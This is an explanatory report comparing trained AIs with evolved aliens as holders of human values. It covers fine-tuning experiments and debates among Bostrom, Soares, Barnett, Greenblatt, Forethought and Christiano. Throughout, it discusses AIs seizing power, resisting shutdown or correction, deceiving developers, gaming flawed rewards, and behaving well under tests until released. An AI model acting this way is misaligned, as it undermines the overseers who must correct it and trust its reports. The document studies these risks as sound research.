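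In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (April 2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan tested a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights on arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and reading. After 300 steps on a single task, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four by between 1.5 and 5 points. When the model learned the four tasks one after another, 300 steps on each made it forget the earlier ones, so the researchers cut the number to 100. The model's general knowledge score then fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies, while it rose slightly under GRPO. But the model became better at following instructions under evolution strategies and slightly worse under GRPO.

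The two methods had moved the weights in almost unrelated directions. But when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions, the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. So two models can be equally good at a task even though their weights are far apart, and the models on the line between them can be good at it too.

### Drift in whatever the reward leaves alone

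Hoy and colleagues explain the large movements as a random walk. Most changes to a model's weights have almost no effect on the task. The 30 copies still get different scores, for other reasons, so each step adds a little of the copies' random numbers to weights that had nothing to do with those scores. For d weights, T steps, N copies and a step size of α, the random walk should cover a distance of about

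√(α²dT/N)

In this experiment, α was 0.00075, d about 4 billion, T 100 and N 30. The formula therefore gives a distance of 87 after the first task, and the measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, T was 400, so the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. The close match in both cases means that nearly all of the movement was noise.

This closely resembles random drift in a population, which also weakens as numbers grow. In the formula, quadrupling the number of copies halves the distance.

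The drift also affected what the models wrote. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on one task, its answers on the other three changed too. The change was 53% as large as on the trained task under evolution strategies and 23% under GRPO. These figures varied a lot across three runs, so the size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

Evolution strategies could therefore produce models that behave similarly on the rewarded task but vary widely in everything else. If a reward for arithmetic barely affects the weights behind a model's honesty, GRPO would probably leave most of what the model learned about honesty intact. The random trials in evolution strategies could shift it slightly, in a different direction each time. Because the starting model learned from human text, this drift could also take it further from human values, though none of the three studies tested this.

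### What has not been swapped

Evolution strategies test only one part of natural selection, learning from how well random variants do. They change the weights of the finished model directly, with no genome, brain development or lifetime learning. There is also no lasting population, because the algorithm merges its 30 copies into a single model at every step and no copy has descendants of its own.

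Picbreeder leaves out much of this too. Its genomes list every connection in a network, so there is no bottleneck, and its networks don't learn during their lives. Shuvaev and colleagues did include a small genome, but they trained it by gradient descent. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures had both innate rewards and lifetime learning, but they had very small networks and lived in a simple grid. An experiment closer to nature would evolve small genomes that build both a network and its reward system, let each network learn during its life, and compare the survivors with networks trained by gradient descent for the same tasks.

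None of the experiments in this section measured values. A Picbreeder network turns positions into colours and has no goals. The language model studies measured correct answers, answer length, and how much the weights and outputs had changed. The nonsense answers are the closest to evidence about values, because they show a model doing what its reward favoured instead of what the researchers wanted. But a model can give short answers out of habit, without caring about brevity when it has a choice.

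Researchers could run a first test of values without inventing a new kind of evolution. They could take one pretrained model and fine-tune a dozen copies with each method, using the same flawed reward, then run every copy through existing tests of blackmail, sabotage and moral judgement for language models. The variation within each dozen would measure spread, and the gap between each dozen's average answers and people's would measure distance.

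## Which process confines values more tightly, and around what

Researchers have argued for more than a decade, mostly without experimental evidence, about whether an alien or an AI would be more like us. They care because either could end up controlling much of the future.

### Why an alien might be closer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an AI could be far less humanlike in its motives than a green, scaly space alien. His argument has roughly three premises:

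1. An alien's ancestors had to find food, avoid injury and reproduce, so it probably has motives connected with these things.
2. If it belongs to a social species, it may also be loyal to its group and resent members who don't do their share.
3. An AI need not care about any of this, because almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, including counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

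This argument is about which AIs could exist, and doesn't show which ones people will build. Bostrom did think simple goals would be easier to give an AI than human ones, but he wrote before large language models, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal in code. He also made an exception for a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original's motives. A language model falls somewhere between an AI with a coded goal and a brain copy, since its training starts from random weights but uses human writing.

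In a 2022 essay, Soares made a stronger claim about the AIs that current methods are likely to produce:

1. Natural selection favours whatever survives and spreads, while developers train AIs to do well at tasks that seem to require intelligence.
2. In both cases, the resulting motives are by-products of what the process favoured.
3. Similar processes are more likely to have similar by-products, and an alien's evolution was more like ours than an AI's training is.
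4. Aliens are therefore more likely than AIs to share some of our values.

Soares thinks a large overlap between human and alien values is plausible but far from certain, partly because human kindness may have depended on unusual conditions. He doesn't think a large overlap between human values and a misaligned AI's values is plausible.

Soares also considers making AIs compete to reproduce in a simulated world, and expects this to bring them almost no closer to us. Their networks would still differ greatly from brains, and the simulated world would differ from nature in many ways. But if selection produces humanlike values only when it acts on something like our biology, aliens with very different biology might not have them either. He mentions possible aliens made of self-replicating crystals, and others with no separation between brain and genome.

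### Why an AI might be closer

In a 2023 online exchange, the researcher Matthew Barnett disputed the preference for aliens over AIs held by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Barnett argued that AIs learn from human data and that people will try hard to align them, at least at first, while an alien's values have no such connection to ours. He likened Greenblatt's preference to favouring aliens over our own genetically engineered descendants, and suspected a bias towards evolved or biological beings. He added that aliens might have redesigned themselves or built their own AIs, in which case their evolution would explain less about what they wanted.

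The argument that aliens would resemble us relies on similar conditions producing similar minds, while Barnett's argument about AI relies on its learning from human text. Text can pass on details of human life that no alien would arrive at independently, such as how to be polite at a funeral. The weakness of Barnett's argument is that an AI might learn these details without caring about them. He accepts that this is possible, but sees little reason to expect a system trained largely on human data to have goals as arbitrary as making paperclips.

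Greenblatt asked him to imagine an AI that has spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text and machine-written data. Developers then select it aggressively for results, which teaches it to trick them and pursue reward ruthlessly. (At one second per token, the 100 trillion tokens Greenblatt gave as the upper end for AIs of the time would take about 3 million years to read.) Greenblatt described this scenario as somewhat worse than what he actually expected.

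Barnett replied that evolution, culture and lifetime learning reward deception too. For example, people might not answer honestly if asked what they would do as dictator of the world. This is a fair reply to the claim that training is unusually likely to produce deceivers, but an alien and an AI could be equally deceptive and still want very different things.

### What the estimates compare

Greenblatt and Barnett both put rough numbers on how good the future would be under different kinds of minds.

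| Estimate by | Who controls the future | Value | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | aliens | 50–90% | human control |
| Greenblatt | AIs that have seized power | 10–30% | human control |
| Barnett | unaligned AIs built at once | 15% | aligned AIs built at once |
| Barnett | unaligned AIs built in 100 years | 25% | aligned AIs built at once |
| Barnett | aligned AIs built in 100 years | 50% | aligned AIs built at once |

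Greenblatt's baseline is a future in which people stay in charge and can think carefully about what to do with it, while Barnett's is aligned AI without delay. Barnett thinks a century's delay would halve the value of aligned AI because he cares more about existing people and communities than about humanity as a species. By his figures, unaligned AI is worth 15% as much as aligned AI if people build both now, but half as much if they build both 100 years from now.

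Barnett and Greenblatt disagree less about AIs than their debate suggests. Both of Barnett's figures for unaligned AI fall within Greenblatt's range, and Greenblatt said they might differ only slightly on the numbers. Barnett gave no figure for aliens, but his argument implies that aliens should do no better than AIs. Most of the disagreement is therefore about aliens, which nobody has observed.

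Soares and Greenblatt agree that aliens would be better than misaligned AIs, but they disagree widely about how close natural selection would bring aliens to human values. Soares guesses that a future run by aliens would lose "orders of magnitude" of value compared with one run by humans who never built superintelligence. That means it would have at most about 1% of the value, whereas Greenblatt's figure is 50–90%.

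Some of this gap comes from considerations other than what aliens would want. Greenblatt feels that aliens are in much the same position as us, so we should be fairly willing to trade places with them. He also gives less weight to any of his own values that seem to be accidents of evolution. Soares's ranking depends partly on consciousness. He puts the odds at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, and thinks conscious AIs would be much rarer. Barnett expects consciousness to be common, because octopuses and humans seem to have evolved it separately.

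These numbers are personal estimates, not measurements, and "50–90%" is not a margin of error. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about his exact figures. Greenblatt had spent about one day on the question of how much worse an AI takeover would be than human control. He guessed that the people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

### An AI that has taken power

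Greenblatt's 10–30% applies only to AIs that have seized power by breaking the law or subverting the normal ways of transferring it, an event he gave about a 25% chance. He considers a successful takeover strong evidence that developers failed to give the AI the values they intended. Soares's comparison also leaves out alignment successes, but by definition, because his essay would count even an AI that wanted what humans want by luck as aligned.

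An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 80% of AIs have broadly human values and would produce 90% as much value as humans if they were in charge. The other 20% have strange values and would produce 5% as much. The average for all AIs is then 73%. Now suppose 5% of the humanlike AIs and 80% of the strange ones seize power. Out of every 100 AIs, 4 humanlike ones and 16 strange ones take over, and the average for those 20 is 22%.

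Barnett could therefore be right that training usually produces values close to ours, while Greenblatt is right about the AIs that take over.

Barnett doubted that a takeover reveals so much about an AI's values, and complained that the word "takeover" was ambiguous. He asked whether it would apply to Europe in the age of imperialism, or to politicians as a class. If people gradually handed AIs most of the world's work and decisions because the AIs did them well, the AIs' power would be little evidence of bad values, whereas a sudden coup would be much stronger evidence.

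### Good on average, bad when it matters

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* looks more closely at this effect, but compares AIs with human dictators instead of aliens. It argues that AIs should on average meet human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, whereas developers mostly reward AIs for being helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor AIs much more closely than a society can monitor its members. But the values of future AIs are much less certain than those of humans, and some of the possibilities are very bad.

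As another invented example, suppose we score minds' values by human standards, with the average person at 0 and better values scoring higher. The scores follow a bell curve, and only minds that score below −2 seize power.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Share that seize power | Average score of those that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs, wide curve | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |
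| AIs, narrow curve | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | −2.3 |

With the wide curve, the average AI is better than the average person, but the average AI that seizes power is worse than the average human who does. Narrowing the curve removes the difference and makes takeovers much rarer.

Forethought objects that whether a mind seizes power depends mostly on its willingness to cooperate and accept limits, and only partly on what it would do with the power. Developers might fail to make an AI accept human control but still succeed in making it care about people. Suppose the same shares of each group seize power, but they do so because they are unwilling to accept limits, a separate trait whose correlation with bad values is only 0.3. The humans who seize power then average −0.7, and the AIs with the wide curve average −0.4. The AIs that seize power are now slightly better than the humans, although the distribution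 of values among all the AIs hasn't changed.

The correlation may also be higher for humans. Forethought suspects that people who seize power are often vengeful or self-obsessed, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. It admits it may be too optimistic about training. Future AIs may do most of their later training on automated tasks, which could give them drives such as finishing on schedule and avoiding unnecessary work. Such an AI might not be cruel, but it could use much of the future for things people don't value.

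Neither Greenblatt nor Soares makes a similar adjustment for aliens. They compare AIs that have gone wrong with aliens in general, although the aliens most likely to take control of our future would be those willing to do so. A fairer comparison might be with alien conquerors, or with AIs that an alien civilisation had lost control of. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so any "aliens" we met could be trained minds too.

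### Unpredictable or merely unknown

The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for proving too much. By his account, they argue that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how it arose, since nobody would have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or use contraception. He takes them to conclude that AIs could want almost anything once they become powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us.

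Hanson objects that our own descendants will also change, through culture and natural selection. He argues that if change makes values unpredictable and unpredictable values are deadly, we should fear our descendants too. Some answer that AIs will change faster or that human desires are less flexible. He replies that culture can change quickly and makes people's desires quite flexible.

This is a good objection to the claim that a mind's origins tell us nothing. It is weaker against Soares's 2022 argument, which is only that some origins are more informative than others. Our descendants will probably start with something like human brains and human parents, at least for a while. An AI trained on human text shares less with us than they do, and it is disputed whether an alien shares even less.

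In a January 2026 discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder questioned whether the surprises were unpredictable. He argued that animals need quick ways to recognise useful things such as sugar, and that these shortcuts will also respond to new things with similar features. On this view, a taste for sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is not very surprising, and researchers should be able to foresee similar errors in AIs. Erich Grunewald answered that this explanation works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasteries. He added that Lieder's account might still show that such errors are very likely, even if researchers can't use it to predict many of the specific ones.

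Even if nobody can predict where a process will end up, separate runs may all end up in the same place. The wide curve in Forethought's argument describes how little people know about AI values, which is different from how much those values vary between runs. The two add up:

variance of a guess about one mind = variance of the guess about the typical mind + variance between runs

Suppose researchers' guess about the typical trained mind's values has a standard deviation of 3, and values vary between training runs with a standard deviation of only 0.5. For evolved minds, suppose these two figures are swapped. A guess about any one mind is then equally uncertain in both cases, with a standard deviation of about 3.04. But accurately measuring one trained mind's values would reduce the uncertainty about the next trained mind's to about 0.7, while measuring one evolved mind's would leave the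 uncertainty about the next at almost 3.04.

Real training probably resembles the trained case here, as long as developers keep using similar text and aiming for similar behaviour. Fine-tuning the same network on the same data usually gives similar results, while evolution seems to fix only broad motives, not what those motives are directed at. Training as companies now practise it therefore probably confines values more tightly than evolution does, though different data could make it much looser. This makes trained minds easier to study, if researchers can measure their values accurately.

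### Choosing among evolved minds

In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as aligned AI. Even at the top of Greenblatt's range, his aliens would only just qualify.

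Christiano warned against assuming that AIs will be like our children, who grow up to do strange but worthwhile things. He suggested that AIs might instead be like an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit, though he thought neither comparison was accurate. He also distinguished whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether its choices would make the future good, since an AI could have feelings that matter and still want a worthless future.

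His most unusual suggestion was to simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. He called the plan implausible, but used it to argue that at least some unaligned minds would be good successors. If the simulated beings came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, it would be hard to say why our values deserved to win over theirs. This argument rests on fairness, so it could succeed even if their values were quite unlike ours.

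He would also test the civilisation first, and release it only if it would do the same for others in our position. Testing can make a wide spread an advantage. In this report's first worked example, about 21% of evolved minds and 0.1% of trained minds were close to humans. With a perfect test, people would need to examine on average about five evolved minds or 740 trained minds to find a close one. A real test could fail if the simulated beings suspected someone was watching and behaved well until their release.

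Christiano still preferred aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before making an irreversible choice. He guessed that a good successor might recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align AI, but said that more thought could move this estimate to 0% or above 90%.

### When shared values do harm

Being closer to human values does not always make a mind safer. Soares points out that an alien who shares some of our concerns is more likely to affect the things we care about. A mind that wants only paperclips has no reason to care whether anyone suffers, but one that knows suffering from experience might want to prevent it, or might want its enemies to suffer. He therefore expects both the best and the worst futures made by non-humans to come from conscious aliens. He guesses that sharing some human values helps on balance, because he thinks cruel aliens are fairly rare.

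Whether he is right depends on how bad the rare cases are. Suppose an indifferent AI would create a future worth 0, and that out of 100 alien species, 30 would create futures worth 10 each, 68 would create futures worth 0, and 2 would create cruel ones. The aliens are better on average only if each cruel future is worth more than −150. Someone who thinks extreme suffering is much worse than happiness is good might prefer the AI, even if they agree that the aliens usually have values closer to ours.

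The same applies to AIs if Barnett is right that human text brings their values closer to ours. That text is full of revenge and cruelty as well as kindness, and training on insecure code has already made some models express hostile views. Forethought thinks sadism is less likely in AIs than in humans, since developers will try not to reward it. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might still cause it, for example by building workers that felt pain if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control them.

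### Which premises evidence could settle

| Premise | Who relies on it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar selection pressures produce similar values | Bostrom, Soares | motives in distantly related animals, and repeated simulations in which goals evolve |
| Learning from human text gives AIs some of our values | Barnett | the choices of models trained on very different text, in situations unlike their training |
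| Attempts to align AIs will still work when they are far more capable | Barnett, Forethought | trends across more capable models, though these may not continue |
| AIs that seize power have much worse values than other AIs | Greenblatt | whether models that resist control also behave worse in other ways |
| Advanced aliens are more often conscious than AIs | Soares | no agreed test |
| We should be willing to trade places with aliens | Greenblatt | moral argument, not experiment |

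Researchers could start on the question about seizing power now by training many small models with different flaws. They could measure how often each model resists shutdown or correction in simulated tasks, and separately how it treats people when its own control is not at stake. A correlation close to 1 between resistance and mistreatment would support Greenblatt's low estimate for AIs that take over. A correlation closer to 0.3 would suggest that an AI can refuse to obey people and still care about them. But small models cannot really seize power, and a capable model might behave well in both kinds of test because it expected to gain from doing so later.
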